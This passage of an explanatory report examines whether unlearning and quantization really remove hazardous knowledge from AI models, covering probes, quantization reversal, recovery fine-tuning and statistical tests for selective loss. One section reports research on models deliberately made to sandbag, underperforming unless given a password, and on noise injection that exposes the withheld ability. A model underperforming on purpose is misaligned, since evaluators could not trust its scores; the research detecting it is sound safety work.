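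Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified network. Each fact has an internal representation, part of which is specific to that fact. Training on the new facts pushes all the representations in the same direction, towards the new kind of answer. The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift crowds out the specific part. If the specific part has size $\sigma$ and the shift has size $s$, the specific part's size relative to the whole is

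$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

This value falls from 1 with no shift to 0.32 when the shift is three times as large as the specific part. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so further training reduces the shift and the model can recall the old facts again. Subtracting the shift eliminated the collapse in the model trained on biographies.

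Some of the forgetting was real, because changes to individual facts accumulated and caused the later decline. When the new answers overlapped with both A and B, recall of both fell steadily and did not return. Whether a drop is reversible therefore depends on the training data, and a single test score isn't enough to tell.

Something similar can happen when developers deliberately try to remove facts from a model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearning suppressed the sentence patterns of a model's answers more than it suppressed the facts themselves. In one test, researchers used a model that had been made to unlearn facts about fictional authors. When they supplied all of the answer except the name, the model gave the supposedly forgotten name about 90% of the time.

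### Traces inside the network

Researchers can also look for the missing knowledge inside a network. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, studied image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten a whole category, such as one kind of animal. They trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to recognise the category from the values in the network's last internal layer. The table gives some of their results for the forgotten category in two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

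| Model | CIFAR-10 output | CIFAR-10 probe | CIFAR-100 output | CIFAR-100 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |
| Retrained without the category | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |

The probe reached 92.5% on the unlearned network, but it also reached 77.4% on a network that had never been trained on the category. Only the 15-point gap is evidence of leftover knowledge, because a network that learns to recognise cats and horses picks up features that also help a probe recognise dogs. SCRUB, which trains the network to give different outputs from the original network on the images to be forgotten, left no such gap. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the network never trained on the category than on either unlearned network, so those results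 give no evidence that knowledge of the category survived.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ten classifiers trained from scratch without the forgotten category. They measured how similar the unlearned networks' internal representations were to those of the ten retrained ones, where 1 means identical. On images from the forgotten category, another network retrained without it scored 0.80. The network unlearned with SCRUB scored 0.52, even though it never identified the category correctly. They also report that such mismatches made information easier to recover by further training.

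A mismatch with a retrained network is ambiguous by itself, though. The lowest similarity, 0.02, came from a method that also cut accuracy on the other categories to 28%. Such severe damage explains at least part of the difference, so the mismatch is poor evidence that the network retains anything.

For language models, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show why output tests can miss what is inside. A model's final layer turns its internal state into a score for every possible next word, and a function called softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Adding the same number $\lambda$ to every score changes nothing:

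$$\text{softmax}(V + \lambda\mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(V).$$

If a change in the model's internal state only raises or lowers all the scores together, the information it carries does not show up in the output. A model could therefore pass every output test of unlearning and still retain that information.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested for such information by training a new output layer on the internal states at each level of the network. They trained it on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%. In one example, three unlearned models gave 2004, 2001 and 2000 as the year of a celebrity's stag party, while the new output layers recovered the right answer, 2005. The new layers also recovered substantial hazardous biology knowledge from models whose normal answers scored almost zero on it. The researchers mainly compared the unlearned models with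 the original model. As the image results show, a model that never learned the material would be a more informative reference.

### Unlearning that rounding reverses

Quantization provides the best evidence that unlearned knowledge can remain in the weights, because it adds no information about the forgotten subject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made language models unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter novels, using methods designed to preserve other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

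The likely explanation is that these methods change the weights very little. Quantization to $N$ bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Rounding to 4 bits uses steps of 0.1, so both values become 0.3 and the edit disappears. At 8 bits the steps are 0.00625, small enough to keep the two values different. The retest in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) fits this account, since 8-bit models mostly behaved like the full-precision ones. Models unlearned with gradient ascent still seemed to have forgotten even at 4 bits, but methods of that kind can lower scores by damaging the model in general.

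The reversal still occurs in some recent work, but it isn't inevitable. *QUAIL* (2026) found recovery rates above 80% in some settings. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results at 4 bits, where the score for forgotten knowledge rose by 9.4 points for news and fell by 5.4 for books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports consistently less recovery with its own method. With *KUDA* (2026), the reduction in hazardous knowledge on WMDP persisted after both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization.

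If rounding the model's weights brings the knowledge back, it was still in them. A failure to return is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because it shows only that the edit was large enough to survive rounding.

### What a recovery test can show

When brief fine-tuning restores a score, as it did for hazardous biology after unlearning with RMU, the model seems to have had the ability all along. But fine-tuning also teaches the model new material. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the news articles they were meant to forget. For one unlearning method, SimNPO, the score for reproducing the articles word for word rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The original model had scored only 56.3, so at least some of the increase must be new memorisation.

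In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models to predict chess moves but left out the training signal for replies to check, the moves a player makes when their king is under attack. Once they restored that signal, the models needed less than 1% of the data that an untrained model would need to learn the skill. (The figure rises to between 3% and 7.5% when counting a warm-up period without the missing examples.) These models had never been taught the skill directly, so rapid learning alone can't prove that an ability was suppressed.

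A more informative measure is the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{data needed by a model never taught the skill}}{\text{data needed by the altered model}},$$

for two models that are otherwise similar. A ratio near 1 means that the altered model relearns no faster than one that was never taught. A higher ratio suggests that something of the skill remains. Marosi and Antal found ratios of 5 to 20 for chess models that had learned to answer check and then lost the skill, whether through unlearning or because the relevant training stopped. Models that had unlearned the skill by gradient ascent largely recovered it within 12 training steps without any examples of replies to check, while the never-taught models barely changed. In models of ordinary web text, where the lost skill was grammatical agreement, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7.

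Adding random noise to a model's weights is another way to look for withheld performance, and it requires no training. Noise normally lowers a model's scores or leaves them unchanged. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), small amounts of noise raised the scores of models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 61% of single random draws of noise produced a larger improvement than any seen in the normal models. For a fine-tuned Mistral model, every draw did. Some of the models performed well only when given a password, and noise never improved their scores when they had it, which suggests that the noise was disrupting the withholding. Researchers had made all of these models underperform, and the method may work less well on a model that came to withhold answers in some other way,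 so a score that doesn't rise is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

### When suppression is enough

A developer can reply that suppressing an ability is enough if no user can bring it back. A customer who uses a model only through a company's interface can't read its internal layers, round its weights or add noise to them. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) accepts that suppression can hold against such users under standard conditions.

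The reply is sound for a model served this way, provided that the developer tests what users can do, such as rephrasing a question or asking it many times. Reisizadeh and colleagues measured how much of the news targeted for unlearning appeared across 64 randomly sampled answers. The original model scored 96.4 and one unlearned with NPO still scored 90.9, although it reproduced almost none of the articles word for word in the standard test. These scores somewhat overstate the danger, because a user would have to pick out the right answer, and a short one such as a year could appear by chance. The developer may also undo the unlearning by quantizing the model to save money after testing it at full precision. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, they may be able to reverse the suppression too.

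Suppression is a much weaker protection once the weights are public, since anyone can then alter them. The same survey defines *true forgetting* as behaving like a model trained from scratch without the material, and describes this as a defence even against people with the weights. That is too optimistic when an attacker also has the missing material. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from its training data. When they restored the documents, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the data that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. They also cite filtered models of similar size that resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), so an attacker might need a lot of data.

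A model's score on a skill it lacks is a poor guide to how much data it would need to learn that skill. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that had almost none of the skill and asked which would acquire it with less data. The models' scores on the skill predicted this 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on how far the models' general training had progressed predicted it 85% of the time. Therefore, when two models fail the same test of a hazardous ability equally badly, the one that is better at everything else will usually be easier to teach.

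## How far performance on one task predicts another

Anyone who concludes from a lower MMLU score that a model has become worse at hacking assumes that a change on one task carries over to the other. Evidence that it does is called *transfer evidence*. Transfer depends on whether the two tasks use the same knowledge or skill, whether the intervention damages what they share, and how small successes and failures on the target task combine into one result.

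### Shared skills and where the damage falls

A hazardous task can combine several skills, and a general benchmark may test only some of them. In vulnerability reproduction, a model receives a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and must construct an input that crashes the program. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of Qwen models on ten such tasks, three times each. In almost every run examined, including the failures, the model named the faulty function and explained the flaw correctly. Success depended on turning the explanation into a working input. Coding questions in a general benchmark may test whether a model understands code but hardly test whether it can construct such an input, so a model could get worse at constructing inputs without its general score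 falling.

Two tasks that use the same weights can also suffer unequally from the same intervention. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, explain this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the original output of each part of the network with the error that rounding introduces. In decibels, the ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = M + S - N.$$

$M$ is large when the weights are large relative to their rounding errors, and it is the same for every task because the weights and errors are. $S$ is large when the task's internal activity lines up with the original weights, and $N$ is large when that activity lines up with the errors. $S$ and especially $N$ differed between ordinary text, common-sense questions and school mathematics, so the same rounding errors disturbed some tasks more than others.

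Someone who compresses a model can also choose which abilities to protect. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) compressed Qwen3.8-27B to 2 bits per weight and tuned the compressed version on records of the original doing software tasks. The compressed version scored 77.3% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, while the original scored 97.7%. Adding mathematics, science and general conversation to the tuning data raised the score to 86.0%, so part of the loss in mathematics came from the choice of tuning data. Someone who tuned a compressed model for cyber attacks could presumably preserve that hazardous ability even if the model's general score was poor.

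### How steps add up to an outcome

Even when two tasks depend on the same skill, a small loss on one can mean a large loss on the other. In the earlier example of a 50-step task with independent errors and no way to correct them, a model with 99% reliability per step succeeded 61% of the time. At 98%, it would succeed only 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$). The one-point drop per step would be hard to detect on many benchmarks, but it eliminates two-fifths of the successes.

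Repeated attempts have the opposite effect. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the user can recognise a success, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 99.9% when $p$ is 50% and 97.2% when $p$ is 30%. A 20-point fall on a test of single attempts would therefore make little difference to a patient attacker, even though it might look like a major reduction in danger.

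Both results depend on the independence assumption and on whether the model can correct itself. In the table, per-step reliability falls from 99% to 98% in the 50-step tasks, and per-attempt reliability falls from 50% to 30% in the others.

| Task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps, no correction | 61% | 36% |
| 50 steps, model notices every error and retries the step once | 99.5% | 98.0% |
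| Ten independent attempts | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| Ten attempts that all succeed or all fail | 50% | 30% |

Repeated attempts succeed or fail together when the obstacle is a missing fact. A model that doesn't know which reagent a procedure needs may give the wrong answer ten times, in which case retrying recovers none of the 20-point drop. Errors within a long task also cluster, because one bad assumption early on can make every later step wrong. For the same average reliability, clustering leaves more runs free of errors than a calculation that treats errors as independent would predict.

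*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both individual steps and final outcomes in the same runs. Models acted as customer-service agents for a telephone company on 114 tasks, each repeated four times. In Gemma-4-31B, 4-bit quantization raised the share of tool calls that named a tool the agent didn't have from 19.5% to 38.3%. With seven calls per task and no room for error, that increase would cut success from about 22% to 3%. The actual success rate went from 66.7% to 65.4%, a difference well within the noise. The benchmark allowed ten failed calls per task, and the model still succeeded in 55% of runs with at least one failed call, at both precisions.

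When Jang and colleagues rescored the same runs with a limit of two failed calls, the gap between the two versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. A hidden loss this large appeared in only one of their ten combinations of model and subject, and they did not rerun the tasks under the stricter limit. Still, the number of failures a setting allows matters for hazardous tasks. An attacker testing a program on their own computer can retry freely, but one wrong move on a guarded network may alert the defenders.

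The vulnerability tasks also left room for mistakes, because a server told the model whether its input had crashed the program and the models submitted about ten inputs per run. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 18 of 30 runs at full precision, 17 at 8 bits and 19 at 4 bits. This is direct evidence that a hazardous ability can survive compression, but a loss of 10 or 15 percentage points could easily go undetected in 30 runs on ten tasks.

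An attacker may also be able to offset a loss of ability by letting the model use more tokens. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research analysed 291 offensive cyber tasks and measured ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. For GPT-5.3 Codex, this length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the model could use ten million tokens instead of two million.

### Recall, reasoning and long texts

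Zhou and colleagues ran more than 800 evaluations of quantized models and corrected the scores for guessing. The table shows how much of their original performance Qwen3 models of different sizes kept after 3-bit GPTQ quantization.

| Parameters | Common sense | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 55.3% | 15.5% | 20.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 70.2% | 39.0% | 23.5% |
| 4 billion | 85.2% | 66.3% | 65.7% |
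| 8 billion | 89.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% |
| 14 billion | 93.7% | 83.6% | 86.4% |

Someone who tested the 1.7-billion-parameter model only on common sense would greatly underestimate its loss of reasoning. The differences were much smaller at 4 bits, where models with at least 7 billion parameters usually kept over 90% of their performance. At 2 bits, all five Qwen3 models kept less than 10% on average, which was too little for a useful comparison. A general score is therefore most misleading about particular abilities when the damage is moderate.

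The evidence is mixed on whether factual knowledge survives quantization better than reasoning does. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning was the most sensitive to precision, perhaps because errors accumulate along a chain of deductions. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found only a small average loss in factual recall, 0.77% for Qwen2.5-7B, and occasional improvements. But in the three larger Qwen3 models in the table, knowledge fell about as much as reasoning. I therefore wouldn't use a loss of reasoning ability to infer whether a model still has hazardous knowledge.

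Quantization usually lowers scores more on harder questions. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model running largely at 4 bits lost 4.17% on AIME problems, 1.40% on a mixture of easy and hard mathematics, and nothing on primary-school problems. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found little change on the two easiest of five levels of mathematics problems and much larger losses on the other three. A decline in one ability can lower scores on a hard test more than on an easy one, so these results don't show that quantization damages advanced mathematics in particular. But hazardous tasks are often hard, so an easy general benchmark may understate how much ability a model has lost on them.

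Tests on long documents can reveal damage that doesn't show up in tests with short questions. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) reports that accuracy at finding information in long texts fell by up to 16% when models were quantized to 4 bits. The drop was smaller on a test of reasoning over long texts, so the loss doesn't depend on length alone.

### Agents that work with tools

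Agent tasks combine long texts, many steps and tool use. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit compression lowered scores for tool use and planning workflows by only 1% to 3%, but lowered accuracy in realistic applications by 10% to 15%.

The contrast is larger in results that Kim collected for another developer's 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B. It scored 96.9% on AIME, less than a point below the original, but solved only 63% as many tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. DeepSWE tasks average about 150 tool calls. If every call had to succeed, a 0.3% loss of reliability per call would explain the drop, since $0.997^{150} = 0.64$. AIME was also too easy to show much difference between the two versions, because the original already got nearly everything right.

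Kim's 3-bit version matched the original on both AIME, where it scored 98.3%, and DeepSWE, where it solved 47 of 113 tasks and the original solved 44. The same number of bits can therefore preserve or damage performance on long tasks, depending on the method. However, Kim developed one of the methods, gave each version only one attempt per DeepSWE task, and took the rival's DeepSWE result from a different test setup, which makes the comparison between the two methods less certain.

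Test setup can reverse a result. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recovered when a tool temporarily failed. With one prompt, 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B beat the 4-bit version by 28.3 points. When Hu rescored the same logs with stricter output-format rules, the 4-bit version won by 15.0 points. Final scores can also fail to reflect changes in behaviour. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their accuracy while changing how they use tools and how they fail.

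These studies don't establish that agent skills usually decline before general ones. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) started from that hypothesis but could not test it because it lacked a matched measure of general quality. None of its three models showed a steady early decline in agent performance as precision fell.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A model's benchmark score may also not predict what people can achieve with the model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading language models of mid-2025,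 with their safety classifiers off. Such models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks.

The main outcome was completing all three of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

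So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12.0% and 27.0%, a benefit of 15 points. That forecast missed the observed difference by about 16 points, although the trial was too small to estimate the true benefit precisely.

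Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had more people complete the step in 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. An analysis the researchers added afterwards estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

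The step calculations help explain how a model could be useful without changing the main outcome. If cell culture became 1.25 times as likely to succeed and nothing else changed, completion would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one more person in a group of 77. The later stages limited completion most, and in cloning the models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences and reagents.

The trial compared people with and without a model, so it doesn't show how much help a damaged model would give. But it is a reason not to treat a 20-point change in a biology score as a 20-point change in danger. The results are also weak evidence of how much current models would help, because the models tested are now old. They included OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks.

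### General and cyber scores of open models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, can be used to check how closely a hazardous ability follows general capability. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them with closed models and put their lag in cyber ability at four to seven months.

The open model GLM-5.2 lagged further behind Claude models on a long task than on short ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. This fits the idea that long tasks magnify small weaknesses, but AISI had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and treats the network result as weaker evidence. AISI also couldn't tell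 whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results may not carry over to better-defended networks.

AISI states that its results support no inferences about other capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models had lagged by an average of four months on its general capability index since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months on its separate cyber index for GLM-5.3, a newer model.

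The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the opposite order for GLM-5.2. It judged the model's general capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The general lag was therefore about six months and the cyber lag about four. The reversal may mean little, since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 score less than two points apart on Epoch's general index, with wide margins of error. But a prediction of the cyber lag based on the general lag could have been wrong by two or three months in either direction.

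Individual models can depart further from the trend. On its cyber index, Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the level expected from earlier progress.

### Predicting damage within one model

Comparing versions of one model that differ only in compression tests prediction more directly. Kim lists results for 12 compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B, published by the software company Unsloth, on DeepSWE and on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With each score expressed as a percentage of the original model's, the two sets of scores have a correlation of about 0.89. Predictions of DeepSWE scores from a straight line fitted to Terminal Bench scores are typically off by about 11 points.

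The errors can be much larger. Two versions kept 73% and 72% of the original's Terminal Bench score but solved only 24% and 61% as many DeepSWE tasks, respectively. The seven versions that kept at least 87% on Terminal Bench kept between 63% and 93% on DeepSWE. These errors are similar in size to the 14.2-point average error that Gan and colleagues found when they applied their calibrated dial to two other benchmarks. Terminal Bench and DeepSWE both involve agents working with code, so a knowledge quiz would probably predict performance in a cyber attack less accurately.

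Performance on one task can predict performance on another as models improve, but not when someone damages a model, even if both tasks use a common factor. Suppose an agent's success rate equals the lower of its scores for understanding the task and using tools. Developers usually improve both abilities in each new model, so a test of understanding predicts success well across models. But if a model scores 80 for understanding and 60 for tool use, lowering its understanding to 65 has no effect on success, while lowering its tool use to 45 instead cuts success by a quarter. Someone relying on the test of understanding would wrongly infer a loss of success in the first case and miss a real loss in the second.

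A compressed model isn't equivalent to a smaller one. At 4 bits, Qwen3.5-27B takes up 14 gigabytes, less than the 18 gigabytes of the 9-billion-parameter version at full precision. Yet it succeeded in 19 of 30 runs in the vulnerability tests, compared with 12 for the smaller model. With so few runs, chance may account for some of that gap.

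## What a study must measure to show a specific loss

Predictions from one task to another are too rough to replace a test of the target itself. A researcher who can test the target should decide which loss to claim before seeing the results. Showing a specific loss requires a comparison with the same model before the intervention, and showing a selective loss also requires control tasks. A *durable loss* is a specific loss that persists despite a realistic attempt to reverse it, so showing one requires a recovery test. If the claim isn't fixed in advance, a developer who finds that chemistry scores fell as far as virology scores can quietly drop the word "selective" and still announce a success.

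### The target before and after

Both versions of the model should get the same questions, prompts, length limits and scoring rules. A change in scoring can affect the results more than the intervention does. In one check in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing the rule for extracting final answers from the same outputs raised a model's measured accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6%. Scoring also affects refusal tests. For one compressed Mistral model, Kadadekar got refusal rates 65 percentage points apart depending on whether simple pattern matching or another language model identified the refusals.

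The score must also capture the content that matters. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes unlearned models that did well on standard measures of forgetting but still revealed the information they were meant to forget. One model, when asked which language an author writes in, still included the word "English" in its answer. Some of these measures count overlap with a reference answer, so scores can fall when only the wording has changed.

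Testing the original model twice is also useful. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that tiny rounding errors can change a model's answers when it runs on different hardware or alongside different requests. They cite accuracy differences of up to 9% for unaltered reasoning models. If the original model's score differs by three points between runs, a three-point drop after an intervention is weak evidence of a loss.

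### The extra fall in the target

To show selective loss, a study needs an adjacent control and a general one, as in TRIAGE. The adjacent control matters because similar tasks share parts of the network. Lizzo and Heck (2026) warn in *Unlearning in LLMs* that simply subtracting one task from a model's weights can damage a similar task. Their method therefore estimates the overlap between the two tasks and tries to preserve it.

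Suppose that a model's score on a 400-question virology test falls from 70% to 45% after unlearning, while its score on a 1,000-question microbiology test falls from 80% to 65%. With $T$ for the target, $C$ for the control, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the extra fall is

$$D = (T_0 - T_1) - (C_0 - C_1) = 25 - 15 = 10 \text{ points}.$$

Economists call this a *difference in differences*. It assumes that general damage alone would have lowered both scores by the same number of points, so that any drop in the virology score beyond the control's 15 points is specific to virology.

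If the four scores came from independent samples of questions, each would have a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions. The standard error of $D$ is the square root of the sum of the four variances:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{400} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{400} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000} + \frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{1000}} = 0.039.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2 to 18 points. This is evidence for a selective loss, but the extra fall could be trivial or larger than the control's whole decline.

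### Why the same questions give a tighter interval

The samples aren't independent, because the model answers the same questions before and after. If the virology test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores will be low, but the drop between them will hardly change. Treating the scores as independent therefore overstates the uncertainty in the drop.

Kübler and colleagues use a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which depends only on the questions where the two versions disagree. If the model loses a share $b$ of the $N$ questions (right before, wrong after) and gains a share $c$ (wrong before, right after), the drop is $b - c$ and its variance is

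$$\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{N}.$$

Suppose the model now gets 120 virology questions wrong that it used to get right, and 20 right that it used to get wrong. For microbiology, the numbers are 190 and 40. The scores are the same as in the earlier example, but the interval for the extra fall narrows to between 4 and 16 points. The interval usually narrows more for mild interventions, where most answers stay the same. Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of only 0.79% in a compressed Llama-3.1 8B. If the compression had done nothing, the chance of a drop at least that large would have been about 1 in 60,000.

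They also recommend leaving out questions whose results are unlikely to change, which cut MMLU-Pro by almost half in one of their tests. That saves money when a study only needs to show whether a model got worse. In a study of selectivity, leaving out stable questions from the target test but not the control could make a loss look selective when it isn't, because it makes the target's percentage drop larger.

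Pairing requires a record of each answer that researchers can match across model versions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning, kept 5,000 individual outcomes but did not link them between conditions, so it had to base an equivalence test on three runs instead.

Even a paired interval accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. The effect of the intervention also varies by chance. Singh compared two 4-bit compression methods that each use a small sample of text to limit the damage. In 5 of 8 comparisons, drawing a different sample from the same collection reversed which method scored higher. A researcher should therefore repeat the unlearning or compression with several random settings and include the variation between runs in the interval.

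### Points or log-odds

The size of the extra fall depends on the scale. A common alternative to percentage points is the *log-odds*, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. On this scale, the virology score falls by 1.05 and the microbiology score by 0.77, so the extra fall in virology is 0.28.

In item response theory, the log-odds of answering a question correctly are $a(\theta - b)$, where $\theta$ is ability, $b$ is now the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination. If ability falls by 1, the log-odds fall by $a$ on every question, whatever its difficulty. A loss of one shared ability should therefore lower the log-odds by roughly the same amount on both tests, if their questions have similar values of $a$ and don't vary too much in difficulty.

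Percentage points and log-odds can rank the same two drops differently. If a target score falls from 60% to 45% and a control score falls from 95% to 85%, the target has fallen further in points (15 against 10), but the control has fallen twice as far in log-odds (1.21 against 0.61). So if a developer used points to claim a selective loss, a critic could use log-odds to dispute it.

Multiple-choice questions add another complication, because the ordinary log-odds scale has a floor of 0%, while random guessing scores about 25% when each question has four options. The table applies three scales to the worked example under that four-option assumption.

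| Scale | Target fall | Control fall | Extra fall | 95% interval if independent | 95% interval if paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 15 | 10 | 2 to 18 | 4 to 16 |
| Log-odds | 1.05 | 0.77 | 0.28 | −0.07 to 0.63 | 0.01 to 0.55 |
| Log-odds after correction for guessing | 1.42 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.06 to 1.01 | 0.17 to 0.91 |

The result is statistically significant on all three scales with pairing, though only barely in ordinary log-odds, and on only two scales without pairing. The claim of selectivity in this example is reasonable but fragile, and reporting only the percentage points would hide that fragility.

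Using a control that starts at the same score as the target avoids most of the disagreement about which scale to use. If the control had also started at 70% and ended at 55%, the target would have fallen further on every scale that preserves the order of scores. Researchers can get closer to this by picking harder microbiology questions, but they should judge difficulty from other models' answers. If they use the original model's answers, the selection will partly reflect which questions it got right or wrong by luck, and its score on them will drift when it is retested, even if nothing has changed.

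### Several doses of the intervention

Measuring how much general damage lowers the target score also avoids the problem of scale. The researcher can prune copies of the original model at random until their microbiology score also falls to 65%, then test them on virology. Suppose the pruned copies score 52%. General damage of that size then lowers the virology score by 18 points, not 15, and the extra fall from unlearning is 7 points. This comparison requires no assumption about points or log-odds. Random pruning may affect one subject more than the other, so a second kind of damage, such as quantization, would be a sensible check.

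The study should also apply the unlearning at several strengths. If the unlearning is selective, virology scores should fall below the curve for general damage at most strengths. SCALPEL's erratic results on common-sense questions at different settings show how misleading a single strength can be. Very high strengths are less informative because scores on both tests reach their minimum.

### Equal effort, then recovery

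The original and altered models should get equal elicitation, with the same tools and the same limits on prompts, attempts and tokens. If an evaluator works for a week on prompts for the original and then reuses them on the altered model, part of the drop may come from prompts that no longer suit the model. The evaluator should choose each version's best prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another, because picking the best of 20 prompts on the test questions themselves would inflate the score. The controls need the same effort, or the target ability may appear to recover more than they do.

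The next step is a recovery test. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests can overstate or understate what unlearning achieved. One reason is that a test can teach the model the answers. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU questions about invented authors existed, so it should have had no way of answering them. Fine-tuning it on some of the questions improved its accuracy on other TOFU questions, so some regularity in the questions must give away the answers.

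Feng and colleagues make the same complaint about an attack that searches for a 100-token string to put before every question. An earlier study had used this attack to raise an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55% on the biology part of WMDP. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers at that accuracy amount to about 1,430 bits (1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55), so the string could contain the answers.

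This calculation is weak evidence. It shows only how much the string could hold, and the earlier researchers had built theirs from fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have encoded answers to more than a thousand others. An experiment by Feng and colleagues gives the complaint more support. They trained a small Llama model on the test answers and used it to help build a string. When they put that string before the questions given to a version of the model that had not been trained on the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have passed on information from the trained model, as they believe, or it may have helped the other version use what it already knew. Building a comparable string without the answer-trained model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

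Some recovered scores are hard to explain as the result of new teaching. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 64.4% on hazardous biology before unlearning and 29.9% after it. Fine-tuning on only five samples of material the model was supposed to keep raised the score to 62.4%, although those samples were unrelated to hazardous biology and couldn't have contained hundreds of answers.

Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may put into the model. Comparison with a never-taught model is a more direct safeguard. A report of a failed recovery should also state the budget used. It is useful to know that fifty documents and five passes did not restore the score, but this falls far short of showing that the knowledge is gone.

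### Several formats and derived abilities

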